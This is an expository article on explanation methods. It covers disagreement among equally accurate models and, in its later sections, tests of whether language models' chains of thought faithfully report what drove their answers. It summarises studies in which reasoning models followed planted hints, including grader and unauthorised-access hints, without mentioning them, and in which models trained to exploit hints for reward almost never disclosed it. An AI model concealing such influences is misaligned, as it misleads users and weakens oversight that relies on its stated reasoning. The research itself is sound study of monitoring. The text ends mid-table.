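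| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Ordinary ensembles | Ensembles using both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Adult income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Credit-card default | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |

*Explanations by SmoothGrad.*

The ensembles agree more often on every dataset, and their accuracy is no worse. Agreement remains low on the two datasets with the most features, although larger ensembles agree more. The single networks may disagree more than usual because the team left out common techniques, such as dropout, that could have made them more alike.

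Two large ensembles agree because each approximates the average of the networks that the training procedure tends to produce. Averaging makes the explanation depend less on the seed, but it does not make the model rely on the right features. If half the networks behave like *a* and half like *b*, every large ensemble behaves like (*a*+*b*)/2, gives the same explanation, and changes its output by 0.5 when the background changes. A loan applicant would get a consistent explanation from a model that still partly relies on a spurious cue. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine fairness or bias.

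### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, object that an average always ranks every feature, even where the models disagree about the order. They keep only the statements that hold for every model in the near-optimal set. First they discard any feature whose attribution is positive in some of these models and negative in others. For the remaining features, they say that feature $i$ is no more important than feature $j$ for input $x$ when

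$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every near-optimal model } h$$

If two good models disagree about the order, the explanation leaves the pair unranked. The result is a partial order.

The motivating example uses a function of four features. The first two have symmetrical roles, the third matters less, and the fourth has no effect. The team trained five small neural networks with similar errors and explained their predictions at a point where all four features had the same value. The average attribution was 4.65 for the second feature and 3.90 for the first, although the two are equally important by design. Four of the networks ranked the second feature higher. The fifth did not, although it had the second-lowest error, and the average does not show this difference. The partial order ranks both features above the third but does not rank them against each other. It omits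 the fourth because its attribution was positive in some networks and negative in others.

Five networks may not represent every good model. For some types of model, Laberge and colleagues can calculate the full range exactly. In an additive model with weights $\omega$, the near-optimal weights form an ellipsoid around the best weights $\omega_S$. Its shape depends on a matrix $G$ calculated from the data, and its size on the extra loss $\delta$ that we allow. Any linear combination $c \cdot \omega$, such as the difference between two attributions, then lies within

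$$c \cdot \omega_S \;\pm\; \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{c^{\top} G^{-1} c}$$

If the difference between two attributions is 3 in the best model and the second term is 2, the difference ranges from 1 to 5 across all good models, so they all rank the two features in the same order. If the second term is 4, the range is −1 to 7, and the good models do not all agree on the order. The team has similar methods for kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

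On a dataset of house prices, they explained why the models predicted a low price for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars. In all good models, the most important reasons were the poor quality of the materials and the very small ground floor. The lack of a garage also lowered the best-fitting model's prediction, but the sign of this effect differed across good models, so the consensus omits it. The near-optimal models' predictions for this house ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars, even though their average errors differed only slightly.

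For *a* and *b*, the consensus on importance is empty, because neither feature matters to both. An empty explanation is less misleading than (0.5,0.5), but it does not help someone who wants to know why *b* rejected their picture. The method suits researchers who want to learn about the data without depending on an arbitrary choice of model. An auditor of a model already in use needs the explanation of that model, even if other good models have different explanations.

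The result also depends on how much extra loss we allow, since a larger tolerance admits more models and a statement is kept only if it holds for all of them. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the number of remaining statements against the tolerance and choosing a point beyond which a small increase would remove few more. Faults in the attribution method also affect the consensus. All four bird and car predictors receive the same conditional Shapley values, so a consensus based on those values would show object and background as equally important, with no sign of uncertainty.

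### Reporting the alternatives

A third option is to report the different explanations separately. For *a* and *b*, readers would learn that one accurate model uses only the object and another uses only the background. Someone who knows the task could then reject the model that uses the background.

Bensmail simulated what happens in genomics when researchers report only an average. Each of 50 simulated researchers tried a grid of ten regularisation strengths on ten divisions of the patients, averaged the 100 resulting explanations, and reported the top 50 genes. To measure how well a reported list $P$ matches an actual model, the study takes the largest share of the list that appears in any single model's own top 50, $T_i$:

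$$\text{provenance}(P) = \max_i \frac{|P \cap T_i|}{|P|}$$

On average, the closest model contained 41 of the 50 genes, so the reported list was at least somewhat like a real model. But the choice of grid largely determined which model was closest. When Bensmail moved the grid towards weaker regularisation, the closest model shifted in the same direction, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. For 43 of the original 50 researchers, the list also combined more genes typical of both strong and weak regularisation than any of the models they had averaged. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 lists.

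The choice of grid could affect which genes a laboratory studies next. Bensmail compared two grids whose models differed in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. After removing the genes common to all types of model, Bensmail took the ten highest-ranked genes from each report. The two lists shared an average of 2.4 genes. This comparison simulates a fixed selection rule, whereas real researchers would also consider what they know about each gene.

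The explanations did not fall into a few distinct groups that could easily be reported separately. With LIME, a clustering algorithm found two groups in all 100 divisions of the patients, but with SHAP it found three in 56 divisions, two in 19 and four or more in the rest. Because the number of groups depended on the explanation method and the important genes changed gradually with the strength of regularisation, Bensmail declines to say how many groups there are. The study recommends that authors report the grid, how the explanations change along it, where the final list came from and the alternatives they discarded.

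This gives the reader more to interpret, and it may not always be necessary. When Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees on the same data and changed only the random seed, the models' explanations were almost identical, so an average would have described them well. Checking how similar the explanations are before averaging them takes little extra work, because the developer has already trained the models.

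### Scoring explanations without an ideal answer

All three responses take the individual explanations as given. To decide which explanation method to trust, researchers often compare its output with an ideal explanation. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that this can reward a method for hiding differences between models. They propose three principles for scoring explanations:

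- *Local contextualization:* the score should allow the best explanation to change with the input.
- *Model relativism:* if two models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, the score should favour different explanations for them.
- *On-manifold evaluation:* the score should not depend on how a model responds to inputs unlike the real data.

The main example is a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features. Common scores use these weights as the ideal explanation and check whether an explanation ranks the features in the same order and gives them the same signs. Any explanation with two positive numbers, the first larger than the second, gets the highest score. Explanations would get the same scores for a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first feature is relatively less important in that model. The scores also favour giving the same explanation for every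 input.

This is a good objection to scores that use only ranks and signs, but a score that compared the actual numbers with each model's own weights would distinguish the two models. The objection is stronger when the ideal explanation comes from people's view of the task. If we score explanations of pictures by whether they highlight the object, a faithful explanation of *b* gets no marks because it highlights the background, while a false explanation that highlights the object gets full marks. Tests with planted cues avoid this mistake if researchers first confirm which cue each model uses.

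Rawal and colleagues' own method, AXE, measures how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. For each input, it keeps only the top $n$ features in the explanation and finds the $k$ real inputs most similar on those features. It then uses the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for the original input. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction matches the model's output. AXE needs no ideal explanation for comparison, and it never runs the model on an edited input.

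AXE avoids edited inputs because a dishonest developer can exploit them. Suppose a lender's model uses race to decide on real applications but switches to a harmless rule when a record looks artificial. An explanation method that edits applications mostly triggers the harmless rule and so produces a false explanation, which then scores well on a test that uses similar edits. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detects this kind of manipulation every time.

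The same deception could defeat a contrastive test with unrealistic edits. But avoiding edits also has a drawback, as the bird and car data show. Suppose someone explains predictor *a* by naming only the background. In the data, the background always matches the object, so it predicts every output of *a* correctly. AXE therefore gives this false explanation a perfect score, the same as the true one. Conditional Shapley values give the same result, because both methods use only inputs that occur in the data. Similarly, if a hiring model ignores gender but uses occupation, gender may still predict its decisions well wherever gender and occupation are correlated. A high AXE score shows that a feature is informative about the output, but the model may not rely on that feature.

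Whether the third principle is a strength therefore depends on the inputs the model will receive. A tester worried about manipulation can use realistic edits that a model could not easily distinguish from real inputs, or collect real examples of the missing combination.

### Using explanations to choose a model

So far, the explanations have come after training. Developers can also use them during training to get a model that relies on the right features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did this in *Right for the Right Reasons*, published in 2017. For each training example $n$ and feature $d$, an expert sets $M_{nd}$ to 1 if the feature should not affect the prediction and to 0 otherwise. If $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class $k$ and 0 for the others, $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta$ holds the model's weights, training minimises

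$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( M_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the middle term penalises large gradients on any feature that the expert marked as irrelevant, and the last term keeps the weights small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

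On the bird and car pictures, the expert would mark the background. If we simplify the penalty to the squared gradient of the output, it is 0 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0.25 for (*a*+*b*)/2. All three fit the data perfectly, so the penalty favors *a* with no loss of accuracy. If the training data conflicted with the intended use, the same penalty would lower the held-out score.

The penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples. A network can have zero gradient at background values of 0 and 1, yet change its output sharply somewhere in between. The penalty would then be zero even though the network still relies on the background. Developers should therefore swap the background after training to check whether the penalty worked.

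This method needs an expert who already knows which features are irrelevant. Marking a hospital tag that always appears in the same corner is easy, but marking the background in thousands of photographs means outlining the object in each. Experts also can't mark a cue they haven't noticed. For such cases, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez also propose training a model without marks, treating the features it relied on as forbidden, and training another. Repeating this produces several models with different explanations, from which an expert can choose.

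The method of Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, which trains several models together, likewise leaves the expert's choice until the end. In its simplest form, a penalty of this type on two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ is

$$\sum_n \big( \nabla f_1(x_n) \cdot \nabla f_2(x_n) \big)^2$$

For each picture, the penalty is 0 for the pair *a* and *b* and 0.25 for the pair *a* and (*a*+*b*)/2, so it favours the first pair. But other pairs also have no penalty. The predictors 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* and −*a*/3 + 4*b*/3 both give the right output for every picture in the data, and their gradients are also at right angles, but both predictors depend on the background. Models that differ in this sense need not correspond to features that a person would recognise, and the set may not include the model that the expert wants.

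The expert also needs a way to compare the candidates, and attributions may not be enough. In the prostate cancer study, clinicians who saw Shapley values from two models chose the one that matched clinical expectations no more often than chance. Experts may find it easier to judge edited inputs. Without interpreting a gradient, they could say that a car in a field is still a car, and the developer could then discard every candidate that labels it a bird.

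## Planted hints and the reasons language models give

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read, but it can be convincing and still have had little to do with the answer. A contrastive test can check this by establishing one thing that did affect the answer. A reader can then look for that thing in the explanation.

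The tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation of the answer B should mention it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation gives the hint as a reason | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
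| Answer moves to the hint | reported | omitted |
| Answer does not move to the hint | wrongly claimed | rightly absent |

The faithfulness rate uses only the top row:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{reported}}{\text{reported} + \text{omitted}}$$

If the hint changes 100 of 500 answers and the model reports the hint's influence in 60 of those cases, the rate is 60 per cent. A model that reported following every hint would score 100 per cent, because the rate excludes the 400 answers the hint did not change.

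The hint is a label-preserving edit, meaning that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model fails only if the hint changes its answer and its explanation doesn't mention the hint, so a model that says it deferred to the professor passes.

### Hint tests on reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biasing features to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts had a pattern in the position of the answers, and others attributed an answer to an authority. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

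In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six types of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. When further reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this in under 2 per cent of cases.

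Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models released up to early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Two automatic classifiers judged the chains of thought in the 10,276 cases where a hint in the text had moved the answer:

| Hint | Answers moved | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the two-stage classifier |
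|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

*The remaining hint type put the wrong answer first in the list of options. It moved only 186 answers and adds no text that a chain of thought could quote.*

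By Claude's judgement, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they are not good evidence that newer models are more faithful. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39 per cent in one and 74.8 per cent in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information.

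Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate for a model therefore means little unless we know which hints were used.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

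The two classifiers disagree most on the professor hint. The two-stage classifier first searches the chain of thought for phrases such as "professor believes" and counts any match as an acknowledgement. It sends only texts without a match to a panel of three language models. Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In at least 43 per cent of the professor cases, the two-stage classifier found an acknowledgement and Claude did not. Such a disagreement could arise when a model notes that a professor favours B but then argues for B on chemical grounds alone.

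Young concludes that models are least open about hints that exert social pressure, such as the professor's opinion. That conclusion depends on the classifier, since the professor's hint has the highest acknowledgment rate of the five under the two-stage version. Young did not check either classifier against human labels, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

A keyword search also found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt required them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that only names an option cannot acknowledge the hint. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer.

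An answer can also change to the hinted one by chance, since a model that is unsure between B and C may give either on a second attempt. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) likewise keeps only questions that each model can answer. This filter roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints, from which it had to calculate the suggested answer. Much of the hint-following had therefore come from questions that the model could not answer by itself.

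### Omissions and false accounts

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can leave out a hint without being false. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any explanation of a few sentences has to leave some of it out. On this view, the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

One study tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the model's chain of thought did not mention the hint. Replacing these chains of thought with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers, even though it did not mention the hint. A mediation analysis, which separates the effect that passes through the chain of thought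 from the effect that bypasses it, also found that part of the hint's effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned it.

This makes the objection plausible in some cases. A professor's opinion might lead a model to search for arguments for B, and one of those arguments might lead it to answer B. The explanation would then be true and would omit only an earlier cause. But a reader would still expect the model to answer B without the professor's opinion, when it actually answers C. The omission is as misleading as a false statement for someone deciding how far to trust the answer.

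Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. If the model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, some of the explanations should mention it. They define faithful@*k* as the probability that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 explanations, this probability came close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was an answer key in tags or a mark beside the suggested answer, sampling more explanations made little difference.

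Even the result of 0.9 is consistent with a model that rarely mentions the hint. If a model mentions it 13 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. A user normally reads only one explanation, which would omit the hint 87 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the model can mention the hint, which is useful for training, but it does not make the explanations that omit it any more informative.

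### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A model can also explain a decision by describing an edited input on which it would have decided differently. MiCE finds such an edit by trying many candidates on the classifier. When a model writes the counterfactual itself, without a search, it is predicting its own behaviour. The tester checks the prediction by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation.

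Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. When asked what would have to be different for it to predict low risk, the model answers that his blood pressure would have to be 110. This answer is informative only if the model does predict low risk at 110 and still predicts high risk at, say, 130.

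To check both conditions, they used three tasks with two to four features each: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They ran seven language models on every combination of feature values, up to 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each prediction. The excess distance of a self-written edit is

$$d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

where $z$ is the original input, $z'$ is the model's edit and $z_M$ is the smallest edit that works. A value of 1 would be the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other.

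| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the prediction, income task, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that matched the smallest possible one, average of all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of OpenAI's o3 on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

*Excess distance covers only the edits that changed the prediction.*

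When the models were not asked for a small edit, they changed far more than they needed to. To raise a predicted house price above 1.5 million dollars, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46 per cent of cases. Anyone could guess that this would work, so it doesn't show where the model's prediction crosses 1.5 million dollars. When the models were asked for a small edit, most of their edits were too small to change the prediction. Inconsistent predictions do not explain these failures. In a check on Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

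In text, large models change their own predictions much more reliably. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the words that justify each label. They measured how often the edit changed the model's prediction, how much of the original text it preserved, and what share of the changes fell on the marked words. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family:

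| Task and model family | Prediction changed | Text preserved | Changes on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA-3, 1B and 70B | 4%, 89% | 70%, 89% | 33%, 50% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5, 1.5B and 72B | 12%, 87% | 72%, 85% | 30%, 59% |
| Sentence pairs, LLaMA-3, 1B and 70B | 20%, 89% | 75%, 78% | 26%, 51% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen-2.5, 1.5B and 72B | 51%, 94% | 73%, 76% | 34%, 50% |

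*Averages over three ways of prompting. B stands for billion parameters.*

With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points. The largest models preserved slightly more of the text than the smallest ones, so their higher success rate did not come from rewriting more. As with MiCE, though, smaller edits might have been enough. Changing "dull" to "engaging" obviously makes a review more positive, but to edit a blood pressure reading successfully, a model has to predict its own threshold. This difference between the tasks probably explains much of the difference from the 2025 results.

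One of the prompting methods instructed the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. The edits became smaller and fell more often on the words human annotators had marked, but they did not change the prediction more reliably. Agreement with annotators can therefore make an explanation look better without making it more faithful. The results for sentence pairs also need some caution, because in the study's sample prompt the model's response treats "a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" as following from "an animal is running outside", which has the entailment backwards.

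Newer models also predict their own answers poorly when part of the input is missing. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that process both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster and predicted what it would answer with both. Supplying the missing part changed the answer for a median of 70.1 per cent of films, but the median rate of predicted change was below 10 per cent on every task. A model given only the plot has no information about which genre the poster will suggest, so repeating its current answer may be its best guess. The models could still have flagged the plot alone as insufficient, but they seldom did.

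### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanation

The hint test checks whether an explanation mentions one particular cause. A more general test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation of the model's output $f(x)$ helps an observer predict its output $f(x')$ for a changed input $x'$.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) traces the idea to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and Hase and colleagues replaced the people with a second model. Yanda Chen and colleagues adapted the test to large language models in 2023. Their version measured only how accurate the predictions were with the explanation. An observer may predict well without one, so later work subtracts the observer's accuracy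 when given only the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of what was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it corrects 9 of every 30 errors, so the NSG is 30 per cent. A misleading explanation has a negative NSG.

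They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting which employees would leave. The records in each pair differed in at most two features, and both were real, so none described an impossible patient. Five other language models predicted a tested model's answer for one record from its answer for the other, with and without its explanation. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, with an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

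An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the task, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family. The team takes this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining still gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

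Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with the failures in the other tests, because the tests measure different things. Suppose the model explains that the patient with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk because of his blood pressure and age. This helps an observer predict that a similar patient with normal blood pressure will get a different answer, so the NSG is positive. The explanation does not give the value at which the answer changes, so the model can still fail to write a minimal counterfactual. If a doctor's guess in the notes had changed the model's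 answer, the explanation could also omit it and fail the hint test. An NSG of one third also means that two thirds of the errors remain uncorrected.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because there is nothing to score when a model ignores the hint. This is a real limitation, but the test was still usable on the open-weight models in Young's study, where, on average, hints changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers. The measure that Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose averages over ordinary features of ordinary records, so it could miss the influence a developer may care about most, a rare one that a model has some reason to leave out of its explanation.

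### Training a model to report hints

Hase and Potts turned simulatability into a training objective. In their hint setting, a model answers a question that contains a cue, and a second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, in up to ten attempts. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the reasoning that misled the simulator less likely. The reward discourages the model from hiding the cue's influence, but not from following the cue.

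They score the result with the G-mean, which includes the bottom row of the table of four outcomes:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects, and the false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would have perfect recall but a G-mean of zero.

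Training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. On SNLI, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false positives below 3 per cent. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's stated reason for its answer was that the act was minor. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to fit her view.

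Hase and Potts also trained models on general changes to benchmark questions, such as asking for the least instead of the most, or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from better explanations.

The figures of 35 and 2 points are on different scales, since one is a G-mean and the other is accuracy. If a cue changed 20 per cent of the answers, raising recall by 75 points would raise accuracy by about 15. Hase and Potts also made the general questions harder by keeping only those on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not rely on its own knowledge. The gap is large even after allowing for both differences.

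This is probably because every hint test measures the same thing, whether a suggestion in the prompt changed the answer, so a model can learn to look for a suggestion and report whether it followed that suggestion. This habit carried over to types of cue that were absent from training, but it carried over poorly to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. On those cues, the G-mean of Qwen3-235B rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with 34 to 72 per cent on cues in favour of an answer. Training in the hint setting also did not help with the general questions.

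A developer could therefore train a model to do very well on hint tests and still not know whether its explanations are faithful elsewhere. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite this gap in *Would This Change Your Answer?* as a reason to test explanations of behaviour whose causes nobody has planted.

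## Counterfactual experiments on unexpected behaviour of language models

In a hint test, the tester plants a possible cause and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. When a model in everyday use makes a strange mistake, nobody has planted anything, and the cause could be any part of a long prompt. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues released CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which one language model looks for odd behaviour in another and runs contrastive tests to find the cause. It has four steps:

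1. *Sample.* The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. *Screen.* An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes/no question that decides whether a single response shows the behaviour.
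3. *Investigate.* The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. The target model gives 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model applies the same yes/no question to all of them.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the investigator's explanation. Only investigations with an average score of at least 8 go into the evaluation data.

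The judge is another run of Claude Opus 4.6, so it may share some of the investigator's blind spots. An investigation costs about two dollars.

### A misread function

In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contains a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies `max` by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down, and adds `min`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that the range was 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The investigator also tried other names:

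| Parameter names | Responses that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Gemma evidently relied on names that sound like the two ends of a range. Replacing either name removed most of the error, so the error depends on both names together. The opposite was true of max(*a*,*b*) on a picture of a bird in nature, where either feature alone kept the output at 1, so no single edit changed it.

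This investigation shows why Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the investigator's written explanations as ground truth. To test whether Gemma had noticed the problem but avoided pointing out a bug, the investigator told it explicitly to look for bugs. The error rate fell from 87 to 43 per cent, but the investigator's report lists the hypothesis as refuted because the error persisted. The evaluation uses only the measured rates, which are sound whether or not that conclusion is right.

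### Differences between rates

The BERT classifiers gave the same output every time for the same input, so any change in a matched set came from the edit. A language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the contrastive test has to compare how often a behaviour occurs. With $n = 30$ responses to each version, the difference in Gemma's error rate and its standard error are

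$$\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2 = \frac{26}{30} - \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.83$$

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat{p}_2(1-\hat{p}_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{30} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{30}} \approx 0.07$$

The error rate fell by 83 percentage points, about 12 standard errors, so chance cannot explain the difference. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. When the investigator added a comment explaining what the parameters do, the rate fell from 87 to 73 per cent. The standard error of that difference is 10 points, so the comment may have had no effect.

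Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into test items called claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and discard the rest. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 responses per version, the measured rates would still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50. Discarding the claims between the two thresholds therefore keeps most of these chance differences out of the data. To save money, the team used only 10 responses per version for the training data described below. About 4 per cent of such edits would then reach 50 points by chance, so some training labels are probably wrong.

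The rate measured before the edit will also tend to be slightly too high, because the investigator flags a behaviour partly for being common in the first 30 responses and then uses those same responses to calculate the rate. A fresh sample of responses to the unedited prompt would remove this bias.

### Edits that change several things

Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims. The false claims are hard to spot because they are about edits the investigator thought were promising enough to try.

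An edit to a long prompt can change more than the investigator intended. For example, an edit meant to rename a function's parameters might also drop a comment that had misled the model. If the error then disappears, the claim "renaming the parameters changes the behaviour" is labelled true, even if the comment alone caused the error. In that case, an observer who understood the model perfectly would reject the claim and be marked wrong. To catch such cases, a language model compares the two prompts without knowing the outcome, describes the difference, and flags edits that change several variables. This filter removes about 10 per cent of the claims that reach it.

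Two other filters remove claims that nobody could be expected to predict. One drops behaviours without a concrete mechanism, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The other repeats each edit from its description and drops the claim if the result does not recur. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and balancing. The main results were the same on the full set.

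### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether interpretability tools help an observer predict a model's behaviour. The tools interpret activations, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each word at each layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features, each with a short label.

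A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUC for telling true claims from false ones, which would be 0.5 for guessing:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
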